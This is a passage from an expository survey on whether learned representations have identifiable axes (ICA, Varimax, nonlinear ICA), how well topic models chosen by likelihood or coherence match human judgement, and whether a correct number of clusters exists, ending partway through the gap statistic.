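If two independent sources are Gaussian with equal variance, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Two independent uniform sources fill a square instead. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be zero. The general result, which Rohe and Zeng trace to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860, is that independent variables keep the same joint distribution under every rotation only if they are Gaussian.

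Kurtosis shows how an algorithm can exploit this. Let two independent sources with variance 1 each have excess kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian. A mixture of them at angle θ has excess kurtosis

κ(θ) = κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This equals κ when the axis lines up with a source and falls to κ/2 at 45 degrees, so searching for the least Gaussian directions recovers the sources. For Gaussian sources, κ is zero, so the value is zero at every angle and the search cannot identify the sources. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that recovery is no longer guaranteed when two or more sources are Gaussian.

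Predictive loss can then determine the units, provided that the analyst replaces the assumption of normal sources, which makes the likelihood the same for every rotation whatever the data look like. If the model instead assumes the right non-normal shape, the likelihood is highest at the true axes.

People often find these axes easier to recognise than the alternatives. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied ICA to word vectors of 512 numbers each. They expected the vectors to remain just as useful for other tasks, since ICA only re-expresses the same information. But in word intrusion tests with five words each, annotators found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA axes and 31% for the original ones, where guessing would give 20%. Scores near 100% were not possible, because the test covered both ends of every axis and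 most axes have a clear meaning at only one end. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) likewise found ICA axes more coherent than three other sets of axes for the same word vectors.

Yet one of Musil and Mareček's axes grouped the surnames of famous people called David. This reflects a regularity in news text, but hardly anyone would list it as a concept.

Photographs are a stronger counterexample. Their independent components are highly non-Gaussian, so the axes are well determined. *Emergence of Visual Saliency from Natural Scenes via Context-Mediated Probability Distributions Coding* likens these components to the filters of simple cells in the visual cortex, each tuned to a particular position, size and orientation. But people sort photographs by what is in them, not by small oriented edges. ICA may also fit only slightly better than simpler methods. Eichhorn,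 Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, report that earlier estimates of how much more statistical redundancy it can remove ranged from insignificant to an extra gain of more than 100%.

When the mixing is nonlinear, non-Gaussian sources are not enough to determine the units, because the percentile construction works for sources of any shape. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues add a restriction on the decoder in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026). If the decoder barely stretches or shrinks distances, two networks trained to the same outputs have internal representations that differ by little more than a rotation, and ICA can remove much of that difference. They distinguish this consistency between training runs from correctness, which is a match with the factors that generated the data. For correctness, the process that generated the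 data must also roughly preserve distances, and the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian.

Nelson and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with known factors. One measure was modularity, the degree to which each unit encodes only one factor. ICA raised the modularity of a plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE, one of the methods in Locatello and colleagues' study, scored 0.59. But Nelson and colleagues used the known factors to choose among trained models, so the experiment does not show how to find a good model without labels.

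An experiment on microscope images of cells shows that the choice of axes can matter even when the information is the same. Classifiers were trained to detect whether a gene had been altered, using one representation with its axes set either by independent component analysis (ICA) or at random. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which split the data on one axis at a time. ICA axes gave better results for all six genes. For MTOR, for example, the probability of ranking an altered sample above an unaltered one was 0.705 with ICA axes and 0.679 with random axes.

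### Sparsity

Psychologists had a solution long before ICA. In 1935 Louis Thurstone proposed rotating the factors until as many loadings as possible were zero, a pattern he called *simple structure*. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, automates the search by finding the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings on each factor, summed over the factors.

In the four-test example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.10. The numerical factor has the same variance. On the general factor all four squared loadings are 0.32, so the variance is zero, as it is for the contrast factor. Varimax selects the verbal and numerical factors because their squared loadings have the higher variance.

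Rohe and Zeng proved that Varimax can be a method of statistical inference as well as a way to make tables tidier. If the true factors are independent and each has heavier tails than a Gaussian, Varimax recovers them in large samples, apart from their order and sign. A factor that is exactly zero in more than five sixths of cases always has such tails, so sparsity fixes the axes in the same way that non-Gaussianity does in ICA.

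Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles this way. When they plotted the leading components against each other, the points lay in streaks running out from the centre, and Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes. Thurstone had recommended looking for these streaks before interpreting any factor. He wrote that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) adds that Varimax's success depends on the sample size, the number of factors and how far the factors' tails depart from the Gaussian.

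The axes that Varimax finds may still not be the ones people want. A factor that affects all tests equally adds nothing to the Varimax criterion, so in the four-test case the method would not select a general ability axis even if general ability were the real cause. The result also depends on which tests the designers chose. Replacing arithmetic with word problems, which require both reading and calculation, would remove some of the zero loadings.

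Language models have a similar freedom. They compute the probability of the next word from the product of a vector f(x) for the preceding text and a vector g(y) for each candidate word. For any invertible matrix M,

f(x)ᵀg(y) = (Mf(x))ᵀ(M⁻ᵀg(y))

so the predictions do not change if M mixes the coordinates of f and its inverse compensates in g. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts and prove that, under certain conditions,

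f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination c of concepts, given the text. The matrix A mixes these values, and b is a constant. This is good theoretical evidence that prediction can make a network represent concepts, but the network's coordinates need not match the concepts one to one. Near-perfect prediction may not guarantee even this linear relationship. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with almost the same predictions whose representations differ by a nonlinear transformation.

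Sparse autoencoders use a sparsity penalty to choose directions in such a space. A sparse dictionary is provably unique under some conditions, but in practice training with different random seeds can produce different features within a shared subspace.

### Time, labels and separate effects

Side information, such as which school each student attends, can fix the axes even when every source is Gaussian. Suppose verbal and numerical ability are independent in each of two schools. In the first school both have variance 1. In the second, verbal ability has variance 4 and numerical ability still has variance 1. The general and contrast factors are uncorrelated in the first school, but in the second each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, a correlation of 0.6. Only the verbal and numerical axes are independent in both schools.

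Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. Their auxiliary variable can be the time of an observation, its recent history or a label. The sources must be independent given that variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. They learn the sources by training a network to tell real pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from pairs with the variable shuffled.

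Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, puts the required variety at more than 2d labelled groups for d Gaussian sources, so ten sources need more than 20 groups. Wu also proved that a mixture of as few as two unlabelled groups can be enough if the decoder is made of linear pieces and the groups lack certain symmetries. However, that result determines the sources only up to a linear map and a shift unless they are also independent within each group. Like the earlier theorems for labelled groups, it assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that those earlier theorems give practitioners no guidance on sample size.

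Knowing the order of observations does not always determine the units. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) shows that if Gaussian factors evolve linearly, a change in the dynamics can compensate for any rotation of the factors. The paper adds that requiring each factor to depend only on its own past does not help, which seems too strong. Suppose one factor carries over 0.9 of its value to the next period and the other 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, each new factor carries over 0.7 of its own value and 0.2 of the other's, which violates the requirement, so different rates of persistence can identify the axes.

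The units that emerge depend on the side information. School labels help separate abilities whose spread differs between schools, but they do not help separate two Gaussian abilities whose distributions are the same in every school. If the labels record which laboratory took each measurement, some units may describe the laboratories' equipment.

Recent work also tries to do without side information by restricting how factors affect the data. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions, and that every combination of factor values can occur. With some technical conditions, these assumptions determine the factors up to their order and scale, even when the factors are correlated. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) similarly relies on the factors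 acting on the data independently, rather than on their values being independent. Simon and colleagues' result is better read as supplying the kind of assumption that the impossibility theorem shows is needed, although they present it as a challenge to the theorem.

They trained 720 invertible networks, half of them with a penalty that encouraged perpendicular effects, on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. All the networks fitted the data about equally well. Those with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, but those without it consistently failed to recover them.

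Simon and colleagues also attribute the partial success of VAEs to the usual encoder, which treats the uncertainty in each unit as independent of the others and so pushes the units towards perpendicular effects. When they made this treatment more flexible, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a dataset of coloured shapes.

The paper uses a ball on a field to illustrate the assumption that every value of one feature can occur with every value of the other. Changing the ball's length and width coordinates moves it in perpendicular directions, and so does changing its distance and angle from a fixed point. On a rectangular field, every length can occur with every width, but the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so the assumption selects length and width. On a baseball outfield, which is roughly a quarter of a ring, it would select distance and angle.

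## Do topics chosen by held-out likelihood match what readers and experts see?

Researchers have compared predictive fit with human judgment most directly in topic modelling. In 2009 Chang and colleagues found that topic models with higher held-out likelihood tended to produce topics that made less sense to readers. Their data support a narrower claim than the one later papers often cite them to prove, that predictive fit and interpretability conflict. The data also do not show which number of topics, K, readers would prefer.

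### Two tests for readers

Chang and colleagues fitted three models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. All three models treat a document as a mixture of topics, but differ in their assumptions about the proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's proportions separately, while LDA draws them from one common distribution. The correlated topic model (CTM) also allows topics to be correlated, so that an article about genetics is more likely to be about disease as well.

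In the word intrusion test, a reader sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so readers can't pick it out just because it is rare. Given *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people pick *apple*. The score for topic k, called model precision, is the share of readers who find the intruder:

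MPₖ = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₖₛ = ωₖ)

Here S is the number of readers, ωₖ is the intruder, iₖₛ is the word that reader s picks, and 1(·) equals 1 when these two words match and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give about 0.17. One LDA topic consisted of *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight readers picked *taxis*, which the model had placed in the topic, so at most one reader found the real intruder.

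The topic intrusion test checks whether topics suit the documents to which the model assigns them. A reader sees the title and first few sentences of a document, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in the document, and the intruder is a random topic with a small share. The score is the topic log odds:

TLO = (1/S) Σₛ [log θ(intruder) − log θ(topic picked by reader s)]

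where θ is the share of the document that the model gives to a topic. If every reader finds the intruder, the score is 0. If the model gives the intruder 0.1% of the document and a reader instead picks a topic with 10%, that reader contributes log(0.001/0.1), or −4.6. Scores were high for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which has one clear subject, and low for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

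Eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, completed each task.

### What the 2009 experiment found

Held-out log-likelihood per word rose with K for every model on both collections:

| Collection | K | pLSI | LDA | CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.3384 | **−7.3214** | −7.3335 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2834 | −7.2761 | **−7.2647** |
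| *New York Times* | 150 | **−7.2382** | −7.2477 | −7.2467 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5378 | **−7.5257** | −7.5332 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4748 | −7.4629 | **−7.4385** |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4355 | −7.4266 | **−7.3872** |

But Chang and colleagues found that human agreement tended to fall as likelihood rose. They suggested that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people. They also reported that CTM, which they judged the best predictor overall, did worst with readers.

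These trends rest on little data, because each line passes through only three points, one for each K. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that such tests need at least 15 readers per topic to detect differences reliably, nearly twice as many as Chang and colleagues used.

The effect of likelihood is also hard to separate from the effect of the number of topics, K. On the *Times*, tripling K raised the log-likelihood by 0.07 to 0.10 per word, while the three models never differed by more than 0.02 at the same K. Most of the variation in likelihood in a plot of human agreement against likelihood therefore comes from K, so the plot cannot show whether lower agreement is due to better prediction or to having more topics.

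Comparing different models at the same K avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. CTM had the highest likelihood in only three of the six rows. With 50 topics, LDA had the highest likelihood on both collections, and readers generally did best with LDA too. Chang and colleagues point out that the word test may have been harder for CTM because an intruder could come from a closely correlated topic.

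The topic intrusion test gives even less support to the idea that larger K harms interpretability. Topic log odds barely changed with K for LDA and pLSI, and worsened only for CTM. That score also depends on how small a share of a document a model assigns to irrelevant topics. If a model assigns the intruder 0.01% of a document instead of 0.1%, the same mistake by a reader lowers the score by 6.9 points instead of 4.6. This could explain part of the difference between CTM and the other models.

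Finally, the likelihoods were not strictly held out. Chang and colleagues used a common approximation that estimates a test document's topic proportions from its words and then scores those same words. A *Times* article had about 120 words after filtering, and a model with 150 topics has 149 free proportions to fit to them. Part of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from fitting the words being scored. This could explain why pLSI's held-out likelihood kept rising with K even as its topics became harder to read, a decline that Chang and colleagues suspected came from overfitting. With 150 topics, pLSI had the highest held-out likelihood of the three models on the *Times*.

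The experiment is still good evidence that an analyst can't assume the model with the highest likelihood has the most readable topics. It is weak evidence that readers prefer 50 topics to 150, and it included no models with fewer than 50.

### Coherence scores

Asking readers is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict their answers. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

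NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

The probabilities come from counting words in short passages, often ten words long, from a large reference text such as Wikipedia. If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log 50 divided by −log 0.005, or 0.74. Independent words score 0, and words that always occur together score 1. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all pairs of its leading words.

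In early experiments, NPMI scores matched readers' judgments reasonably well, and developers then largely stopped consulting readers. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *Times* articles, using 50 topics throughout. One of the neural models, the Dirichlet-VAE, clearly scored highest on NPMI. In tests with readers, it did better than LDA on word intrusion, but LDA did better when readers rated how closely a topic's words were related. The correlation between NPMI and readers' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the test and the reference text. In simulated comparisons between models, even the best coherence scores showed a significant difference about a fifth of the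 time when readers' judgments showed none.

The largest disagreements among the *Times* topics help to explain this:

| Some of the topic's leading words | NPMI | Readers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 100% |

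NPMI is low for the last two topics, perhaps because their words, though related in meaning, rarely occur within ten words of each other. The first two topics show that a topic can fail the word intrusion test and still be meaningful. They correspond to property listings and obituaries, which any editor at the newspaper would recognise, but a stranger who sees only the words has trouble telling which word doesn't belong.

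Because Hoyle and colleagues kept K at 50, their results do not show which K readers prefer. They suggest, however, that coherence scores could favour splitting topics into narrower ones. Readers knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and 70% for the Dirichlet-VAE, and topics with less familiar words tended to have higher coherence (NPMI). An LDA topic with *tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone* and *depression* scored 0.394, while its narrower neural counterpart, with *tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc* and *weakening*, scored 0.446.

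### Recent tests with readers

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of topics, K, in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, and recruited ten philosophy students as judges. Coherence, scored with a measure related to NPMI, was higher with 50 topics than with 10 for all six kinds of model, rising from 0.47 to 0.55 for LDA. An analyst who chose K by coherence would therefore have picked the largest or nearly the largest model every time, much as one choosing by likelihood would have in the 2009 experiment.

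The students mostly did better with fewer topics, though with LDA they did better with more. For BERTopic, which clusters documents using a language model's numerical representations of them, the students found every intruder with 10 topics and 82% with 54. The perfect score comes from only ten topics and five students, and Prouteau and colleagues concluded that they had too few judgments to settle the effect of the number of topics. They recommend using few topics to survey a whole field and more to study a particular theory.

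Coherence also ranked the methods badly. Top2Vec, another method that clusters documents, had the highest coherence of the six at every K and the lowest accuracy on word intrusion, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence but the highest accuracy, 90%.

Some of the decline in accuracy with K may come from the test itself. Prouteau and colleagues found that students did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words. The intruder in a list of football words might be *senate* in a small model, but *wicket* in a larger one that has split sport into several topics. *Wicket* is harder to spot, even if the football topic is clear.

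Word intrusion also can't directly reveal when a model has split one category into several topics. Football, tennis and cycling topics would all pass, although the librarians had a single heading for sport. Prouteau and colleagues therefore added a test called topic word mixing, in which students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. The mixed lists combined topics that were close in meaning, so if a model had split one concept between two topics, their mixture would tend to look like a single topic. The three best scores all came from models with ten topics. This suggests that larger models have more topics that readers can't tell apart, but agreement between students was only fair, and the confidence intervals for some models were wide.

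People can also judge topics by trying to use them. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, asked 120 people questions that required them to combine information from many documents, before and after they had used a topic tool. One collection consisted of summaries of bills in the US Congress, which already had official categories:

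| Method | Topics | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 65 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| TopicGPT (a language model proposes topics) | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| The TopicGPT procedure with a small model, Mistral-7B | 317 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| BASS (users approve or revise suggested topics) | 46 on average | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The model with 317 topics has the highest purity because small groups can easily contain only one kind of bill. Its adjusted Rand index, which also falls when bills of the same kind are split across topics, is close to the chance level of 0. The method in which users controlled the topics scored highest on that index.

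The official categories have two levels, with 21 broad subjects and 112 narrower ones. LDA's 65 topics are too many to match the broad subjects one-to-one and too few to match the narrower ones, so whether the model splits or merges categories depends on which level an analyst uses.

Participants found the language models' topics easier to read than LDA's word lists, and judges generally preferred the answers that people wrote with their help. But the topics were often too generic for specialised collections. For 2,000 science fiction summaries written around 16 themes, TopicGPT produced only four topics. The models in this study are now old, so these numbers may not hold for current ones. But the results show that splits and merges also occur when likelihood isn't used to choose the number of topics.

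Language models can also judge topics. In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) had them rate how coherent each topic was and how distinct it was from the others. They also asked the language models which themes of a document its topic words left out, which helps to find missing concepts. But football and tennis are distinct themes, so a distinctness rating gives no reason to object if a topic model separates them. Deciding whether the topic model has split one category in two requires a list of the categories people use.

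### Matching topics to experts' concepts

Chuang (2013), in *Designing Visual Text Analysis Methods to Support Sensemaking and Modeling*, obtained such a list for information visualisation, the study of how charts and other graphics help people explore data. Ten experts named the significant research areas in the field and gave typical terms and papers for each. Chuang and colleagues used the resulting 202 concepts as the reference in their comparison.

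Each expert listed between 18 and 22 areas, but on average only about 12 areas on one expert's list matched areas on another's, so no topic model could match all ten lists perfectly. The online form showed twenty empty boxes by default, which may have influenced how finely the experts divided the field, although they could add more.

To compare topics with concepts on a large scale, Chuang first needed to know when people would regard two lists of words as the same concept. Online workers gave 1,000 ratings of 167 pairs of topics, which Chuang used to convert a numerical measure of similarity into the probability that a person would say a given topic and concept match. From these probabilities, Chuang calculated how likely each topic was to be junk (matching no concept) or fused (matching two or more), and how likely each concept was to be missing (matched by no topic) or repeated (matched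 by two or more).

Suppose a topic matches three concepts with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the matches are independent, the topic's junk score is the probability that it matches none of them, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability of exactly one match is 0.628, so the probability of two or more, its fused score, is 0.228. The scores for missing and repeated concepts are calculated the same way, by comparing one concept with all the topics.

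Models with many topics would have an unfair advantage without a correction for chance. If each topic has a 2% probability of matching a concept by accident, a model with 80 topics has an 80% probability of at least one accidental match. Chuang estimated how many matches would occur by chance and removed them before calculating the scores.

Chuang then fitted LDA with 10,816 settings, varying K from 1 to 80 along with α and β, which control the model's priors. In effect, β adds a small imaginary count of every word in the vocabulary to each topic, so a larger β spreads each topic over more words. Similarly, a larger α spreads each document over more topics.

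The effect of K depended heavily on these priors. With β = 0.25 and α = 5/K, the models found up to 75% of the experts' concepts, but adding topics beyond the first ten helped little. The number of one-to-one matches between concepts and topics peaked at K = 18. Beyond that, new topics mostly repeated concepts already found, and from about 40 topics onwards, more and more topics combined several concepts.

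With β = 0.001 and α = 50/K, the models found at most 40% of the concepts, at K = 8. Adding topics beyond about 15 produced only junk. When β was above 0.25, larger models covered most of the concepts, but mainly through fused topics. About 10% of the concepts appeared only within a narrow range of settings.

Adding topics can cause merges, and one likely reason is that β adds the same imaginary counts to every topic, however little text the topic has. With a vocabulary of 4,000 words, β = 0.25 adds 1,000 imaginary words to each topic. If 442 abstracts of 100 words each are divided among 80 topics, the average topic has about 550 real words. The imaginary words then outweigh the real ones and blur the differences between topics.

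The best K, 18, is close to the number of areas each expert listed. It may therefore reflect how finely the survey led experts to divide the field, so a form with fifty boxes might have favoured a larger K.

The best K also depends on how one measures a match. In a separate comparison, Chuang selected the LDA model that shared the most information with 28 concepts that at least three experts had named. This model had 50 topics, the largest number tried, and all four kinds of fault: 22 topics were junk, graphs and networks were repeated, perception and animation were missing, and one topic fused collaboration with the visualisation of biological data. Shared information tends to favour a large K because it can't fall when a topic splits in two. For the same field, the selected model had 18 topics in one comparison and 50 in the other, though the two used different ranges of priors and so are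 not strictly comparable.

No K can overcome the limits of word counts either. By the same measure of shared information, this LDA model recovered the equivalent of 41% of the 28 concepts. An idealised model that was given the papers belonging to each concept, but could represent the concepts only by the words in the abstracts, recovered 58%. Most of LDA's shortfall therefore came from relying on words alone, whereas experts also define research areas by other things, such as their important papers.

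### Priors that limit splitting

Chuang's models, like the LDA models of Chang and colleagues, used a symmetric prior, which treats all topics as equally common before the data arrive. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, in *Rethinking LDA*, tested an alternative in which the model learns how common each topic is. Under either prior, the probability that the next word in document d comes from topic t is

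(Nₜ + αmₜ) / (N + α)

where Nₜ is the number of words in the document already assigned to topic t, N is the number of words assigned so far, and α is the total weight of the prior. A symmetric prior sets mₜ to 1/K for every topic. An asymmetric prior lets mₜ differ, so that a theme found throughout the collection can have a large value and a rare theme a small one. With a symmetric prior, the model has an incentive to divide a very common theme among several topics, because it expects all topics to be about equally common.

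On 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, the asymmetric prior gave a higher held-out log-likelihood per word at every K:

| K | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric prior | −6.18 | −6.18 | −6.16 | −6.13 |
| Asymmetric prior | −6.15 | −6.13 | −6.11 | −6.10 |

A model with 25 topics and the asymmetric prior predicted slightly better than one with 75 topics and the symmetric prior, so an unsuitable prior can explain part of the apparent need for more topics. The likelihood estimates are also stricter than those of Chang and colleagues, because each word is predicted from only the words before it. Even so, likelihood kept rising under both priors up to 100 topics, the largest number tried.

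Wallach and colleagues then followed the words in the largest topic of a 25-topic model as they increased the number of topics. With the asymmetric prior, seven topics still held 80% of those words when the model had 100 topics. With the symmetric prior, the words spread across many more topics. Across all topics, going from 25 to 100 topics with the asymmetric prior changed the model less than going from 25 to 50 with the symmetric prior. They describe new topics as beginning to "nibble away" at existing ones rather than splitting them evenly, and argue that choosing too many topics is less risky than choosing too few.

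This is good evidence that the prior affects how much topics split, but weaker evidence about whether topics match concepts that people recognise. The patent abstracts contained words such as *the*, *of* and *and*, and the most heavily used topic in the asymmetric model with 50 topics consisted of such words. The largest topic at K = 25 was probably similar, and the fact that the model kept it together does not show that it would do the same for sport or medicine. Wallach and colleagues did not test their topics with readers or against a list of concepts.

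### Choosing K after fitting

An analyst doesn't have to settle on a single K. Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul argue in *Multiscale analysis of count data through topic alignment* that a true K may not exist. They link the topics of models with different K, so an analyst can follow a topic from a small model to a larger one and see whether it persists or divides. If a sports topic divides into football and tennis, the analyst can use the broad topic for one purpose and the narrower ones for another.

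Girrbach and Akata's method, SAE-TM, treats the features of a sparse autoencoder as topic atoms and groups them into any number of topics after training. It estimates which words go with each atom, using a separate background distribution to account for words that are common everywhere. It then averages the word vectors of each atom's most probable words and uses k-means to group atoms with similar averages.

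In Girrbach and Akata's method, reconstruction loss shapes the atoms, and the user can choose the number of topics, K, by any standard, including a match with an expert's list. LDA combines these two choices. Girrbach and Akata report more coherent topics than strong competing methods produce, with similar diversity. This is only modest evidence that people would recognise the topics, because coherence scores agree poorly with readers' judgements.

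Merging atoms can repair some splits. Atoms for football, tennis and cycling have related words, so k-means may well join them into a topic that matches the librarians' heading for sport. It is less likely to join the atoms of a category whose members share few words, and Chuang found that some of the experts' concepts lacked a shared vocabulary. K-means also assigns each atom whole, so if one atom already combines collaboration with biological data, the two will stay together at every K.

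## Is there a correct number of clusters to find?

Girrbach and Akata let the user set the number of topics after fitting, which makes sense only if the data don't determine that number. Cluster analysts have long disagreed about whether data do. Some look for the number of groups that are really there. Others hold that the number depends on what the groups are for, so two people could analyse the same data, report different numbers and both be right.

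### Counting groups in a known distribution

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) describes a mixture of five Gaussian distributions in a plane. Two of them share a centre and differ only in their covariances, so the density has only four peaks. Only a shallow valley separates two of those peaks, so a suitable cutoff gives three regions of high density.

An analyst who had estimated this distribution perfectly would have the best possible held-out likelihood, but would still have to choose between three, four and five clusters.

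Hennig concludes that the aim of the analysis determines what counts as a cluster. If an image database shows users one picture for each cluster, every member must resemble the central picture. But when a biologist sorts animals into species, one species can vary greatly in size and range. K-means penalises large distances within a cluster, so it could split such a species into several clusters. Hennig calls the biologist's aim realist, because it concerns a structure that exists whether or not anyone wants it, and contrasts it with constructive aims, such as dividing customers into convenient market segments.

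The data alone can't determine which clusters are correct, even when the aim is to find categories that really exist. Male and female are real categories, but if men and women answer an attitude survey in much the same way, clustering the answers won't separate them.

An analyst could keep changing the aim until the clusters look right. Hennig reports that researchers who came for advice often discovered what they wanted only after seeing a result, for example that very small clusters were useless to them. Hennig considers such changes legitimate, but researchers who make them will normally need new data to convince anyone else.

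In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) propose judging a clustering by its end use. This works best when the use has a measurable result. If the clusters compress data for a later forecast, the best K is the one that gives the best forecasts, and people can choose it without settling whether the groups are real. Judging by use works less well for exploration, where people don't yet know what they will do with the groups. Von Luxburg and colleagues suggest sorting clustering problems into types, each with its own tests, instead of looking for one algorithm that suits every field.

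Researchers who compare algorithms usually take a third position. They use data with known classes and count a method as successful if it recovers them. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the classes capture all meaningful structure, so dividing them further adds needless complexity.

The best argument for this position is that the alternatives are easy to rig. An algorithm designed to minimise some quantity will usually do best when algorithms are scored by that quantity, whereas labels are chosen independently of what the algorithm minimises. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, add that labels can specify which kind of clustering people care about in a given context. On that reading, the benchmarkers don't really disagree with Hennig, because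 the labels reflect an aim. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) further relaxes the assumption of a single correct clustering by allowing experts to supply several reference partitions of one dataset.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Perhaps a general method could still find the right K if it met a few reasonable requirements. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed three for any function that takes the distances between points and returns a partition:

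- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number, as in a change from metres to feet, leaves the partition unchanged.
- *Richness*: every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: the partition stays the same if distances within clusters shrink or stay equal while distances between clusters grow or stay equal.

Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three. The conflict already appears with three points, A, B and C.

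Richness guarantees that some set of distances puts all three points in one cluster, and consistency keeps them together if those distances shrink. The function therefore joins all three points whenever no distance exceeds some length, say 1. Richness also guarantees that some other distances give the clusters {A, B} and {C}. Consistency preserves this split if A and B move closer together and C moves further from both. Suppose the split holds whenever AB is at most 1 and the other two distances are at least 10.

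Now let AB = 0.1 and AC = BC = 1. No distance exceeds 1, so all three points belong in one cluster. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives AB = 1 and AC = BC = 10, so C belongs in its own cluster. This contradicts scale invariance, which requires the same partition before and after the multiplication. Other values in place of 1 and 10 lead to the same contradiction.

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the closest clusters, satisfies a different pair depending on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it violates richness because it never returns any other number. If it stops at a fixed distance, it violates scale invariance.

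Stopping merges at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency, as *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* illustrates. Take three points, A, B and C, each at distance 1 from the others, and join points no further apart than half the largest distance. The limit is 0.5, so each point is its own cluster. If A and B move apart to a distance of 2, the limit rises to 1 and both join C, so moving two clusters apart merges all three.

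Consistency is the requirement most open to doubt. *Clustering Redemption* describes a cluster whose points move closer together to form two tight subgroups. Most people would now count two clusters instead of one, but consistency requires the clustering to stay the same because the distances within the original cluster have only shrunk.

Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the impossibility is largely an artefact of how Kleinberg framed the problem. They applied the requirements to a measure that scores any given partition, instead of to a function that must return one. Consistency then requires only that tightening a partition's clusters and moving them apart doesn't lower its score. Another partition's score may rise by more, so the best K can change. They showed that several natural measures satisfy all the restated requirements.

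That leaves the theorem with little force as an argument against a correct K, but it doesn't tell us which K is correct, because several measures pass and they can give their highest scores to different partitions of the same data.

### Three ways to choose K

Practitioners often start by running k-means with different numbers of clusters, K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plotting W, the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster. They look for an elbow, the value of K after which the curve flattens. An elbow counts as evidence of clusters because dividing a real group should reduce W by much less than separating two groups does.

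But W, like any training loss, falls as K grows even when there are no groups. If points lie evenly along a line of length 1, the best K clusters are equal segments and W = 1/(12K²), so going from one cluster to two cuts W by three quarters.

In 2001 Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the *gap statistic* to correct for this. The analyst

1. clusters the data for each K and records log W;
2. generates many artificial datasets with points spread evenly over the same range, and clusters them in the same way;
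3. subtracts the log W of the real data from the average log W of the artificial data, which gives Gap(K);
4. picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1), less an allowance for simulation error.
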